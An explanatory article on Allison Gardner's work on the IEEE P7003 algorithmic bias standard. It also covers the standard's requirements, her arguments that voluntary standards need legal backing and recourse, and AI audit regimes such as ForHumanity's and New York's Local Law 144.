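# Allison Gardner's work on AI standards and the IEEE P7003 algorithmic bias standard

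## Who is Allison Gardner, and what part did Gardner play in AI standards?

Allison Gardner is a British data scientist and AI ethics researcher who has been the Labour MP for Stoke-on-Trent South since July 2024. Before entering Parliament, she volunteered on a technical standard for algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how a system treats people or groups. The standard belongs to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes computing and engineering standards. The IEEE drafted it under the project name P7003 and published it in January 2025 as IEEE 7003-2024.

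Gardner came to AI through biology. Her PhD at the University of Manchester, finished in 2016, used models to predict amyloid mutations, which make proteins clump together. At Keele University she taught bioinformatics and ran a foundation year for science students, and later a degree apprenticeship in data science. She also researched the use of machine learning to predict disease. According to Finding Ada's *Dr Allison Gardner*, she co-founded Women Leading in AI in 2018, a group that wants women to shape the rules for the technology. In 2019 she said of biased AI that "women in particular are most likely to be negatively affected," in Keele University's *Keele academic discusses women and AI at Chatham House*. She later advised NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, on AI. UK Parliament's *Dr Allison Gardner* dates her service from the general election of 4 July 2024,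 when she won her seat by 627 votes.

### Standard, certificate, audit, law

Much of Gardner's public argument depends on keeping four things apart. Take a bicycle helmet.

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree how to do something. A helmet standard, for instance, might set how hard a knock a helmet should withstand and how to test it. Manufacturers can ignore the standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. Certification is a certifying body's formal statement that a helmet meets the criteria, represented by a sticker inside the helmet. In an independent audit, someone who neither made the helmet nor gains from the result checks it against the criteria, perhaps by retesting a few from a shop. A law can forbid shops to sell helmets that fail. Each of these can exist without the others, so a maker may print "meets the standard" on the box of a helmet that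 no outsider has tested.

P7003 is a voluntary standard. On a call in October 2019, which Gardner did not attend, its volunteers discussed a neighbouring IEEE project that had settled for a "recommended practice", a weaker kind of document that uses "should" instead of "shall". The P7003 group preferred to aim for a full standard, partly because, according to IEEE's minutes for that month, a standard is "not a binding instrument" anyway, except on people who declare that they follow it.

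The IEEE handles certification separately. In 2019 it was building an ethics certification programme, and Ansgar Koene, who chaired the P7003 group, was working with the people responsible for it. According to IEEE's minutes for May 2019, the programme's corporate membership requirements made it difficult to bring in other P7003 volunteers. The IEEE (2022) specification for certifying systems on algorithmic bias also came from a separate expert group.

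Gardner attended both days of a two-day meeting in February and March 2019, part of which the group spent discussing how to persuade companies to use a voluntary ethics standard. Takashi Egawa of the electronics company NEC, who had worked on many standards, including some that nobody uses, introduced the discussion. The group saw two routes. Regulators might one day accept compliance with the standard as evidence of compliance with the law, though the group conceded that it had no control over this. Or companies might want to show customers that their systems deserved trust, which would work better if well-known auditing firms lent the standard their reputation. The points appear without names in IEEE's minutes, so they can't be treated as Gardner's own views.

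### How volunteers write an IEEE standard

In May 2018, Christy Bahn of the IEEE's staff explained to the P7003 volunteers how a standard is developed, according to the minutes (IEEE, 2018). A study group may first spend up to six months finding out whether enough people are interested. A sponsoring committee then has to approve a project authorisation request, which fixes the purpose and scope of the work. After that, a working group has four years to draft the text, and can ask for one or two more. The draft goes through a ballot, with a public review and a round of answering comments. Members may not show drafts to anyone outside the group until the standard is approved. An approved standard stays valid for ten years.

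Members met by conference call about once a month, usually for ninety minutes, and could not approve even the previous meeting's minutes without a quorum. Between calls, small teams wrote the sections in shared online documents, and each team had a leader who pulled the material together. The IEEE did not pay members to take part, and Maroussia Lévesque, an independent member, raised the problem of finding money for people without an industry employer. The IEEE's minutes for April 2019 record a plea for everyone to share funding opportunities.

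The members also had to learn how standards are written. A standard has "normative" text, which sets out what a user must do to claim compliance, and "informative" text, which gives background and help. Requirements use the verb "shall", and a user should be able to verify whether each one has been met. Many members found this hard. According to IEEE's minutes for February 2019, they acknowledged that many of them had little experience with standards and that some of the drafts were closer to academic discussion than to guidance a developer could follow.

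This way of working makes it hard to credit individuals. A paragraph in a standard may start with one volunteer, go through a team, a technical editor and a restructuring, and then change again in response to ballot comments. The published text doesn't list who wrote each clause.

### What Gardner did on P7003

Most short accounts of Gardner's role go back to one statement, that Gardner works on P7003, "providing a framework for Algorithmic Impact Assessments". It appears in two speaker biographies for events, Response-ability.tech's *Dr Allison Gardner* and JUMP's *Allison Gardner*. An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may affect and how its makers will prevent harm, ideally made before the system goes into use. The statement could mean that Gardner was providing the framework, or that P7003 was and Gardner was one of many people working on it. The biographies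 use the same wording and very likely share an origin, so comparing them doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

The working group's minutes are better evidence because someone wrote them at the time for colleagues who had been on the call, not to make a speaker look impressive. They list Gardner as attending a dozen or more meetings between July 2018 and July 2021, always with Keele University as the affiliation.

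Gardner first appears in IEEE's minutes for July 2018, listed without voting rights. She is not on the attendance lists for April or May. On the July call she suggested police use of algorithms as a possible "use case", the group's term for a worked example, and agreed to develop one. By September she was preparing others on health and on UCAS, the service that handles British university applications, according to IEEE's minutes for that month. Little of this could have reached the published standard in its original form, because the group moved its case studies into an internal document at the two-day meeting in 2019. It considered a standard the wrong place to present particular organisations as bad examples.

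People on that first call also discussed impact assessment. The team working on "outcomes evaluation" was discussing whether to look beyond a system's immediate results to its wider effects on society, and Gardner thought the section could include them. Most people on the call preferred to keep impact assessment there rather than give it its own section, and to have someone check the other sections for overlaps.

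Six months later, in January 2019, Gerlinde Weger, an independent consultant, told the group that she and "Allison" had developed a document on AI impact and risk assessment. They had begun it as part of a section on how systems categorise people, but it had outgrown that section. Koene suggested a new subgroup that the other sections could refer to. IEEE's minutes for that month give only Allison's first name, and Gardner was absent that day, but no other Allison appears on the group's attendance lists from this period.

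This is the best available evidence for the first reading of the biographies. Gardner worked with Weger to write a framework for impact assessment within P7003. The minutes don't support reading the biographies to mean that Gardner alone supplied the standard's framework.

Gardner was busiest in the following months, attending every meeting from February to July 2019. In April she volunteered as the group's liaison to the other IEEE projects on ethical design, which meant a monthly call to look for overlaps between the drafts. She also offered to lead the section on "go/no-go" decisions, the points at which a project should stop and reconsider, if nobody else would. When the group proposed dropping a section on resilience, she pressed it to keep that section's important points, such as having a human in the loop, elsewhere in the draft. IEEE's minutes for July 2019 list her first name beside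 four sections: stakeholder analysis, risk and impact assessment, evaluation of processing, and outcomes evaluation.

The stakeholder section gives some idea of what this involved. The team had started a table of types of data and the groups of people each type might disproportionately affect. In May 2019 the team wanted to show the table to outside charities, such as one for homeless people, and ask what was missing. IEEE rules required a separate vote for each organisation, so the group put off the decision until the team had chosen one. A more serious concern was that such a table might go out of date too quickly to serve as binding text, and that the standard would need a more general method for working out who is affected. By July the team had separated the people a system affects from those who influence how others design and use it. The minutes present this as the team's progress and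 do not show which member thought of it.

Others soon reported on the same sections. Trish Shaw, of the consultancy Beyond Reach, reported for both the stakeholder and the risk teams in September 2019 (IEEE's minutes for September 2019), and Weger did so in December. At the December meeting, Weger described the risk and impact draft as more or less complete and credited a "big push" that she and Gardner had made the year before (IEEE's minutes for December 2019, issued in early 2020). The group marked the section complete in October 2020, with Gardner on the call.

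It did not stay complete, as the team was taking the original document apart in July 2021 to fit the format of the other sections. Gardner attended that month's meeting as a voting member, and IEEE's minutes for it are the latest found that record her attendance. She is not on the attendance lists for July or October 2022. In October 2022 the volunteers were still revising the scope of the whole standard and collecting up-to-date versions of every section for a new master document. IEEE's minutes for that month show that "Risk and Impact Assessment" was still a heading in the outline, but it is unclear how much of the text beneath it was still Gardner's and Weger's.

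The IEEE's board approved the standard two years later, in December 2024. Gardner never chaired the group. Horizon's *IEEE P70003 standard on algorithmic bias is published*, from the research institute where Koene used to work, lists Koene as chair, while the official IEEE page (2025) lists Weger, Gardner's former co-author. Gardner was not vice-chair when she joined either, as Chris Clifton of Purdue University had taken that post in April 2018.

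IEEE standards name their working group's members in the opening pages. *Contributing to IEEE on Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a case study by Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, reproduces such a page from a draft of P7003. The minutes and biographies do not establish whether Gardner is on the final list, or in what capacity, but anyone can check the published standard, which is free to read through the IEEE's GET Program. A listing would confirm that the IEEE counted her as a participant at the end, but it would not connect her with any clause, and no available source does.

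### ISO, BSI and ForHumanity

The evidence for Gardner's other standards work is much thinner. ForHumanity's *Allison Gardner* describes her as working with the ISO (International Organization for Standardization) and the BSI (British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body) on standards for AI and machine learning. It gives no committee, document or date, so the claim can't be checked in the way that the P7003 minutes allow. The claim is plausible for someone already active at the IEEE, but it supports nothing more specific than participation.

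The same biography describes Gardner as a ForHumanity Fellow in ethics and bias, and as a consultant to companies on developing algorithmic impact assessments. ForHumanity published the biography, so it is good evidence for the fellowship. The organisation is a non-profit that writes criteria for independent audits of AI systems. In these audits, the step after a standard, an outsider checks whether a company has done what it claims. Ryan Carrier, who appears on the P7003 working group's lists under ForHumanity's name, attended several of the same meetings as Gardner in 2019.

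## What does the IEEE algorithmic bias standard ask developers to do?

IEEE 7003-2024 asks developers to work out which biases their system needs to do its job, look for biases it doesn't need, and record their decisions about both. It also asks them to maintain that record for as long as the system is in use. When the project began, its proposers hoped for a stronger standard under which developers could earn a certificate.

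### From "certify" to "address"

Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham proposed the standard with Paula Boddington of the University of Oxford. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Koene (2017) described its aim as revealing the social effects of algorithms and countering differences in results that a system's purpose does not justify. UnBias, a research project that Koene helped to lead, announced in *IEEE Standard for Algorithm Bias Considerations* (2017) that the standard's working group planned its first web meeting for 5 May 2017. IEEE's minutes for August 2017 list Koene as chair and Boddington as vice-chair.

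*IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth, 2018) projected publication two and a half to three years after the proposal, but it took nearly eight years. IEEE's official record dates the board's approval to 11 December 2024 and publication to 24 January 2025. Gerlinde Weger had become chair by then. *The Bias Against Bias*, an IEEE article from before publication, already calls Koene the former chair. This change of chair explains why accounts differ on who led the group.

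The standard promised more at first than it did later. Under the 2017 scope, which AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations* preserves, it would help its users, meaning developers, "certify how they worked to address and eliminate issues of negative bias". Negative bias included relying on poor data, or on information that conflicts with discrimination law. It also included bias against groups the law does not protect, if it harmed them and there were good reasons to think it inappropriate. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), Koene expected that "certification under this standard" would let developers show customers and regulators that they had followed up-to-date best practice.

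By May 2018, the wording had changed, and Koene and colleagues wrote that developers would "assert" how they had dealt with bias. An assertion does not require a certifying body. They did not explain the change, but added that the standard should make systems easier for outsiders such as regulators to audit.

In September 2022 the group noticed that the standard's official scope, set in the project authorisation request, no longer matched the draft. The scope still "talks about certification which we are not doing", according to IEEE's minutes. It also referred to specific methodologies, which the group had been avoiding, and covered only the creation of a system, while the draft covered the system's whole life. A standard may cover less than its authorisation request sets out but not more, according to IEEE's minutes for October 2022. The group voted to write a new request.

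IEEE's minutes for November 2022 mention removing the word "certification" because certification "is not a goal of standards". The remark follows a comment about suggestions that the group had not taken up, so it is unclear from the minutes whether the group removed the word. The published text suggests that it stayed, at least in part. The scope, in IEEE's full description, now refers to "processes and methodologies to help users address issues of bias", but the purpose, in IEEE's catalogue entry, still refers to "certification-oriented processes and methodologies". A hurried reader could take that as the offer of a certificate, which the group had said in 2022 it was not making.

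The minutes don't include a reason for also removing "eliminate" and "negative". The most likely reason is that the group had come to see eliminating bias as the wrong goal.

### Why the standard accepts some bias

A shop that offers store credit wants its algorithm to turn down people who can't repay, a bias most people would not object to. Christopher Clifton, the group's vice-chair, uses this example in IEEE's article and points out that a system with no bias at all would make its decisions at random. He would call a bias against men or women in the same algorithm unwanted. Clare James, another member, adds that a health app for women ought to be biased towards women.

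Under Koene's test for unwanted bias, any difference in how a system treats two people should come from facts about them that are relevant to the task. If nobody can trace the difference to such facts, it is probably unwanted bias. The working group's IEEE announcement of the standard goes further and refers to "optimizing productive bias" while reducing the harmful kind.

The test is useful, but its result depends heavily on who describes the task. Suppose a car insurer charges more in certain postcodes because drivers there make more claims. The postcode is relevant to predicting claims, but it may also correlate closely with ethnicity. Koene and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2018 paper by distinguishing "unjustified" bias, for which nobody has given an operational reason, from "inappropriate" bias, which is legally or morally unacceptable where the system operates. The insurer's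 pricing could be justified by the claims data and still be inappropriate.

### The steps, worked through a health algorithm

The steps are easiest to follow on a system with a known fault. US hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3%. The algorithm did not use race as an input, yet at that cut-off Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

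The developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated giving equally sick patients the same chance of being put forward, the Black share of that group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

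The IEEE standard did not exist at the time, so the question is what its steps might have caught.

Developers start with a bias profile, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes as a record of everything an organisation considers and decides about bias over the system's whole life. An early entry would state the system's purpose. In this case, the developers would have had to write "find the patients who most need help" beside "predict cost", and then justify using the second to do the first. IEEE's article lists the choice of target as a separate source of bias, and gives the example of software that manages workers for maximum output and ignores their health. This entry would have been the most likely to expose the fault, provided that somebody on the team was willing to question the target.

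Developers also identify the stakeholders, both the people who use the system and the people it affects. In Koene and colleagues' example of an online shop, this means thinking early about likely groups of customers and whether some, such as people with visual impairments, need special attention. For the hospital, the list would include Black patients and anyone who struggles to see a doctor. Developers still have to do this if they leave race out of the inputs, because someone has to know patients' race to find out whether the scores treat them differently.

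Data representation is about whether the data include enough people from each group. The health algorithm might well have passed this check, because the hospital sample included more than 6,000 Black patients. The problem was what the data measured about them, which a developer would not have found by only counting patients.

Developers then validate the system by testing it on data set aside for the purpose. The standard includes criteria for choosing those data "for bias quality control", according to IEEE's official summary. The result depends on what developers test for. Black and White patients with the same score from the algorithm went on to cost roughly the same, but there was a clear gap in how ill they were. Developers who tested only against cost, the target they had trained the algorithm on, would have found almost nothing wrong.

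The standard also asks developers to establish and communicate the "application boundaries", the uses for which they have designed and validated the system. The online shop's system might be limited to certain age ranges or types of product. The health algorithm's developers could honestly have listed forecasting spending, which an insurer might reasonably want for its budget, but not choosing who gets extra care until someone had tested the scores against patients' health.

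The published scope uses the term "user expectation management" for guidance to users. This guidance is meant to stop people misreading a system's output, for instance by mistaking a correlation for a cause. The hospital asked doctors to consider patients who scored above the 55th percentile but below the automatic cut-off. Those doctors needed to know that a very sick patient could score low because little had been spent on their care.

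According to IEEE's article, developers should repeat the process at regular intervals, especially while the system is in operation, because its users and their habits change. They should also return to the bias profile before using the system in a new setting. If they find a serious problem, they can fix the algorithm or stop using it. For the health algorithm, though, repeating a cost-based test every year would have produced the same reassuring result each time.

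The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a correction. They measured the bias by counting how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same scores. A new score that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. *Ethical Funding for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which Gardner co-wrote, cites the case and states that the correction eliminated the bias, but about 16% of it remained. This error would matter in a bias profile, because a team that read there that the bias had been eliminated would have no reason to keep looking for it.

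### Is there a pass mark, and can outsiders check?

The standard's published scope and purpose don't name a fairness metric, such as equal error rates for men and women, or set a level that a system must reach. The working group also avoided specific methodologies, and it chose not to define bias in its revised authorisation request, so as not to constrain how people used the standard, according to IEEE's minutes for November 2022. In 2018, Koene and colleagues planned to list types of solution with links to current research, reasoning that the best method depends on the context and that the research was moving quickly.

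There is a good argument for not prescribing a fairness metric. The health algorithm looked fair when the researchers compared costs and unfair when they compared illness, so it would have passed a standard that prescribed the wrong metric. The drawback is that two developers with similar systems could follow the same process, reach opposite decisions about what to tolerate, and both say they had followed the standard.

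An outside auditor with access to the bias profile could check whether the developers had identified stakeholders and recorded their reasons. But the standard's published purpose refers to developers communicating with users and regulators, which is much less than giving them access to check for themselves. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had both the scores and patients' medical records. An auditor with only the paperwork might have found it in order and missed the bias.

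For that reason, Koene promises too much in Horizon's announcement of the standard by saying it will provide the accountability "to show algorithms are developed and applied without issues of negative bias". Developers who follow the standard can show what they did about bias, but showing that none is left would require evidence about the system's results and some agreement on how to measure them.

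The group itself had worried since 2017 that most of its members came from Europe and the United States. Koene and colleagues reported that 17 of the 39 members who gave a location in early 2018 were in the US or the UK. The omission of disability was more surprising, because the 2018 paper had used visually impaired shoppers as an example. In October 2022, members noted that the draft still did not deal with disability rights, according to IEEE's minutes. A month later, someone had written the material but nobody had added it to the draft.

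Members also disagreed about how many worked examples to give readers. In September 2022 they wanted three. By October some preferred to leave examples to a later project on using the standard, while others thought one good example might be enough. IEEE's page for the group lists no active projects.

### Outside criticism and use

Criticism from outside the group is hard to find. UnBias' *Comment on IEEE Standard for Algorithm Bias Considerations* (2017) appears to be an automatic notice that one blog post had linked to another, though its title suggests a formal response from USACM, the US policy body of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals. It stemmed from a panel discussion in Washington on 14 September 2017, where Koene represented the IEEE's ethics standards, according to UnBias' *USACM Panel on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*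 (2017). ACM SIGAI's *National Press Club USACM Panel* lists the seven principles the panel focused on, which include auditability, and access and redress. No USACM objection to P7003 has come to light.

Five years later, in November 2022, the P7003 group criticised a newer ACM statement on responsible algorithms. The statement singled out discrimination as a harm but gave "no guidance on how to achieve the recommendations", according to IEEE's minutes of the discussion. Whatever its limits, P7003 does offer that guidance by taking developers through stakeholders, data and testing.

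There is little evidence that developers use the standard. In February 2025, within two weeks of its publication, DLA Piper suggested that organisations might draw on parts of it to meet legal duties on bias, such as those in the European Union's AI Act and a Colorado law on AI. Researchers have started to cite it, including in *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025), a review of algorithmic bias in that field, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for people who audit AI. These citations show that researchers in related fields know of the standard, but not that anyone has built a system with it. No company is known to have publicly claimed to follow it from start to finish.

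### IEEE CertifAIEd

The IEEE issues certificates through a separate scheme, IEEE CertifAIEd, which covers transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. Its bias criteria come from the IEEE's 2022 specification.

An IEEE-authorised assessor examines a system and the setting in which it operates, then decides which requirements apply. The organisation supplies evidence that it meets them, and a certifier reviews the assessor's findings before the organisation receives a certificate. The health algorithm's makers, for example, would have had to defend their choice of cost to someone outside the company as well as justify it in their own bias profile. That could have exposed the fault, but only if the assessor had asked for results by race and by illness.

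In September 2022 the P7003 volunteers asked how the mention of certification in their old scope related to CertifAIEd, and IEEE's minutes contain no answer. A company can hold a CertifAIEd certificate for bias without having followed IEEE 7003-2024, and following the standard doesn't require it to show its bias profile to an assessor.

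## Why does Gardner say that voluntary standards are not enough?

Gardner argues that a voluntary standard does little about developers who build a biased system without realising it, because they have no reason to look for a standard. She also argues that people harmed by an algorithm need a way to challenge it, which existing standards and regulations neglect. She made these arguments in three texts between 2020 and 2022, and was still attending P7003 meetings in July 2021. Attending them was consistent with her view, since a standard can be worth writing even if it needs a law to back it up.

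### 2020: guidelines had not stopped the government

Gardner's *Don't write off algorithms*, a 2020 article for The Conversation, mostly defends algorithms. British public bodies had been withdrawing them all year after legal challenges and design failures, and Gardner worried that people would turn against the useful ones too. She gives everyday examples of these. Glasgow was trialling street lights that respond to noise, air pollution and footfall. National Grid used AI and drones to inspect 7,200 miles of overhead power lines. The agency that oversees MOT tests, the roadworthiness checks on British vehicles, used AI to identify garages that might be doing the tests badly, and halved its enforcement visits.

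Gardner thought the technology was not good enough to use safely in high-risk cases such as awarding grades or visas, and that sometimes the answer was not to use AI at all. The government had published guidelines on trustworthy AI and invested in several expert advisory bodies, but had still got many things wrong. She concluded that guidelines "aren't necessarily enough".

This claim, which is about guidelines, is weaker than the one she made a year later. She did not rely on law, which she described as slow, exposed to lobbying and outpaced by the technology. She wanted "quicker nudges" alongside adequate regulation. She suggested an "AI Infomark", an idea from Women Leading in AI, the network she co-founded. It would appear on any government app, website or document that used AI, and would direct people to information about how the system worked and its risks.

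Gardner did not say whether the teams behind the failed algorithms had followed the guidelines, which matters to the argument. If they ignored good guidelines, the remedy is enforcement, but if they followed them and failed anyway, the guidelines need improving.

### 2021: standards without a statute

A year later, Gardner, Smith and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to standards as well in *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI*. They listed the principles, frameworks and standards then available, including the IEEE series that P7003 belongs to, and wrote that these, "in the absence of statutory requirements, are still not enough" to keep unintentional bias out of AI systems.

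Gardner and her four co-authors were mainly worried about unintentional problems, caused by developers who did not know what could go wrong. They found a significant gap in how universities taught data science and AI. Professional qualifications were starting to appear, but developers would take them only if they knew about them, were open to them and faced some demand for them. Gardner and her co-authors thought that without a legal or professional requirement, this education was not keeping up with the technology.

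Their evidence came largely from British cases around August 2020. The Home Office suspended an algorithm for sorting visa applications after a legal challenge. Campaigners won an appeal over South Wales Police's trial of facial recognition. Several councils withdrew algorithms they had used in child welfare. The first two cases support the argument well, because legal action achieved what guidelines had not. In another of the paper's examples, West Midlands Police suspended a system for predicting serious violence on the advice of its ethics committee. That case weakens the argument, because it shows that an advisory body can sometimes stop a bad system, at least when the organisation listens.

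Gardner and colleagues also wrote that independent AI auditing had "yet to reach maturity" but was "highly likely" to become a standard requirement. This forecast is weaker than a demand that Parliament make audits compulsory.

### 2022: the claimant who cannot protest

In *Responsibility, Recourse, and Redress*, Gardner (2022) turned to the people affected by algorithms. In August 2020, students marched in London against an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, which decide university entry in much of the UK. By Gardner's account, the algorithm relied on schools' past performance and teachers' ratings, while schools assessed the grades for smaller groups of students themselves. She credited the exams regulator, Ofqual, with being open about the algorithm, but thought the design had built existing educational and social biases into the results.

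The students had several advantages. They all got their results on the same day, so the unfairness was easy to see. Schools, parents and universities had an interest in the outcome. The students were also academically able, and many came from privileged and supportive homes.

Gardner then imagined someone who is refused disability support, or loses it, partly because of an algorithm. A junior administrator makes the final decision but defers to the system, so the decision is in effect automated. The claimant may not know that an algorithm was involved, and Gardner wrote that "they cannot challenge what they do not know to exist." If they find out, they may be too ill, too poor or too busy to look for an advocate, and may not know what to ask.

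The administrator's role complicates the example. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data protection law that applied in Britain, gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing. A benefits office could argue that a person had made this decision, even if that person only clicked "approve".

If the refusal letter carried the AI Infomark that Gardner proposed earlier, the claimant would know that an algorithm had played a part, but would still lack the health, money or time to do anything about it.

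The *Guest Editors' Introduction* (2022) to the same issue summarises Gardner's conclusion that principles, standards and regulations all severely neglect recourse (a way to challenge a decision) and redress (putting right the harm it did). She wanted designers and regulators to start from the citizen and assume that things will go wrong. This argument goes further than the 2021 paper. Even a compulsory standard would not help the disability claimant much if it dealt only with what developers should do.

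### The 2019 plan from Women Leading in AI

Women Leading in AI had already proposed stronger remedies than the Infomark. *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI*, the consultancy Best Practice AI's account of the launch in Parliament, lists the group's ten recommendations from 2019. It is unclear which of them Gardner drafted.

The disability claim shows how the group's proposals fit together. The group wanted AI to be regulated like medicines, which a company cannot sell until a regulator has approved them. The benefits office would also have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, because the system has a significant effect on individuals. If the office refused the claim, it would have to tell the claimant that a machine had made the decision, how the machine had reached it, and what would need to change for a different result. A claimant who was still unhappy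 could complain to a new regulatory body, which could investigate, audit the algorithm and fine organisations that broke data protection, equality or human rights law.

The group also proposed a "Certificate of Fairness", with a mark to display it and criteria set at industry level, as in food labelling. Most of the other recommendations were about jobs and skills, such as requiring companies to publish AI's effect on their workforce and to offer retraining.

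The comparison with medicines has an obvious weakness, because a pill stays the same after it passes its trials, while a developer may update an algorithm every month or a council may use it on a different population. The list doesn't specify whether each change would need new approval. There was also some disagreement at the launch about who should regulate. Sue Daley of techUK, the technology industry's trade body, wanted people to consider building on an existing institution to avoid duplication.

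One recommendation was to offer companies "reduced liability" as an incentive to obtain a Certificate of Fairness. This is hard to reconcile with Gardner's later concern for redress. If a certified system wrongly refused the disability claim, the company's certificate could make it harder for the claimant to get compensation, depending on how the law defined the reduction.

### Paying only for trustworthy AI

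The 2021 paper proposes a remedy that needs no new law. Funders would require anyone applying for a grant to build an AI system to include a Trustworthy AI Statement, a section explaining how the project will avoid harm. Two of the paper's authors worked at the Health Foundation, a charity that funds research.

Gardner and colleagues drafted eight criteria for it, and applicants would have to address each one or explain why it didn't apply. A team that wanted money for software to assess disability claims would first have to justify using AI at all. It would then have to:

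- involve people from under-represented groups, including disabled people, throughout the project
- set out the expected benefits and losses for different groups, including in the long term
- document where its data came from, whom they represent, and how it will protect them
- explain its choice of fairness tests, what it will do about any bias it finds, and how it will protect whistleblowers
- make the system explainable, or fully justify using one that isn't
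- commit to breaking down its data and results by gender, age and race
- describe who is responsible for developing and adopting the system.

The funder could reject an application that had no statement, or one that it expected to produce unfair outcomes for some groups.

The second half of the proposal is about checking the statements, since making one doesn't guarantee that a project will follow it. Review panels would need people with the skills to judge the statements, and grant managers would check that projects kept to them once funded. Funders would also set up Trustworthy AI boards to give advice, help monitor projects and offer whistleblowers a safe way to report concerns. The closest precedent in the paper is Horizon 2020, the European Union's €79 billion research fund. Its ethics experts could screen proposals, write requirements into the grant agreement and audit projects that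 broke those requirements. An audit could lead to the grant being reduced or cancelled.

To show that small changes in procedure can work, the paper cites orchestras where the proportion of women rose from 5% to 35% after auditions began to be held behind a screen. This is not a close comparison, because the screen took away the information judges were using to discriminate, whether they liked it or not, while a statement asks applicants to write about their intentions. A better comparison is the Gender Equality Statement that two British research funds, worth £2.2 billion together, required from applicants. The paper describes the rules for this statement but gives no evidence that it changed any projects.

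Gardner and her co-authors acknowledge that the boards would cost a lot, so funders might adopt only the statement. Statements could then become "ethics-washing", in which applicants learn to write the right things and carry on as before. Gardner and her co-authors reply that the problem may shrink as governance improves, and that even a bad statement leaves a record for someone to audit later, though this reply works only if someone does the audit.

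They also concede that some applicants might take their projects to funders who don't ask for a statement. Voluntary standards have the same problem, because careful funders lose applicants to less careful ones. They reply that regulation will probably arrive anyway, and that designing a system properly is easier than repairing it afterwards. Their remedy was meant to work without a law, but this reply makes it depend on one.

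### Auditing algorithms like company accounts

ForHumanity, the non-profit where Gardner was a Fellow, wants governments to make independent audits of AI compulsory. The 2021 paper describes ForHumanity's framework in one sentence, as an example of how to audit AI. ForHumanity wrote the detailed rules in its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023), and there is no evidence that Gardner helped draft them.

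The model comes from financial auditing, where outside accountants check a company's books against common rules. ForHumanity turns laws such as the GDPR into a list of criteria, ideally with a regulator's approval. The company and an auditor agree on which system the audit covers, and the company hands over evidence such as procedure manuals, logs and databases. The auditor then decides whether the company meets each criterion. As in an IEEE standard, "shall" marks what is compulsory. A company can decline a "should" criterion, but only if it documents the risk and explains why it accepts it. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, a shorter statement of the rules, excludes partial certificates, so a company either passes or fails.

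A certificate lasts twelve months, and the auditor can withdraw it early, for example after a data breach or if the system drifts from its agreed purpose.

The company being audited pays the auditor, so an auditor who fails a client may not be hired again the next year. To guard against this, ForHumanity bars auditors from advising the companies they audit or selling them any other service, makes them liable if they falsely certify a system, and requires them to let it inspect their working papers. These rules are sensible, but the auditor still depends on the client for its fee. Financial auditing offers only limited reassurance, because ForHumanity takes its definition of independence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved its accounts.

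A second objection, which also applies to the IEEE standard's bias profile, is that much of the evidence is paperwork, and a team can thoroughly document a bad decision.

### New York's compulsory bias audits

ForHumanity also trains auditors for New York City's Local Law 144, which offers the best evidence so far on what happens when a government requires bias audits. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It was the first of its kind in the United States, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026).

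New York City's AI hiring law covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

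The main test is an "impact ratio". If software selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean that the software selected both groups at the same rate.

Some software gives each candidate a score instead. Auditors then compare the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score for all candidates. *Local Law 144* (2023) tested these metrics on theoretical examples and real recruitment data, and concluded that they cannot reliably detect bias. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, half the men score 90, half the women score 55, and everyone else scores 40. Exactly half of each group is above the median, so the ratio is a perfect 1. But an employer who interviews only people with scores above 80 will interview no women.

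An audit can give false assurance in this way. The employer in the example could publish an excellent result, and a rejected candidate who read it would think the software had treated her fairly.

Auditors may also examine too little. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave open whether an audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring decision, including what managers do with the scores. An employer can sometimes rely on data from other employers' use of the software. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits conducted under the law and found problems with the reliability of the data and with which demographic groups were tested. Both work for Eticas, which makes software for these audits, so they have direct experience of the current rules and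 a commercial interest in better ones.

Auditors can do more than the legal minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who do these audits, adds checks on governance and risk to the calculation, on the grounds that mathematics alone does not capture the effects of bias. But an employer who wants only the minimum can look for an auditor who offers that.

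*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues of only 19 audits published in the law's first six months. The figure is hard to interpret because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Some that published nothing may have broken the law, while others may have correctly concluded that their software played too small a part in their decisions to be covered.

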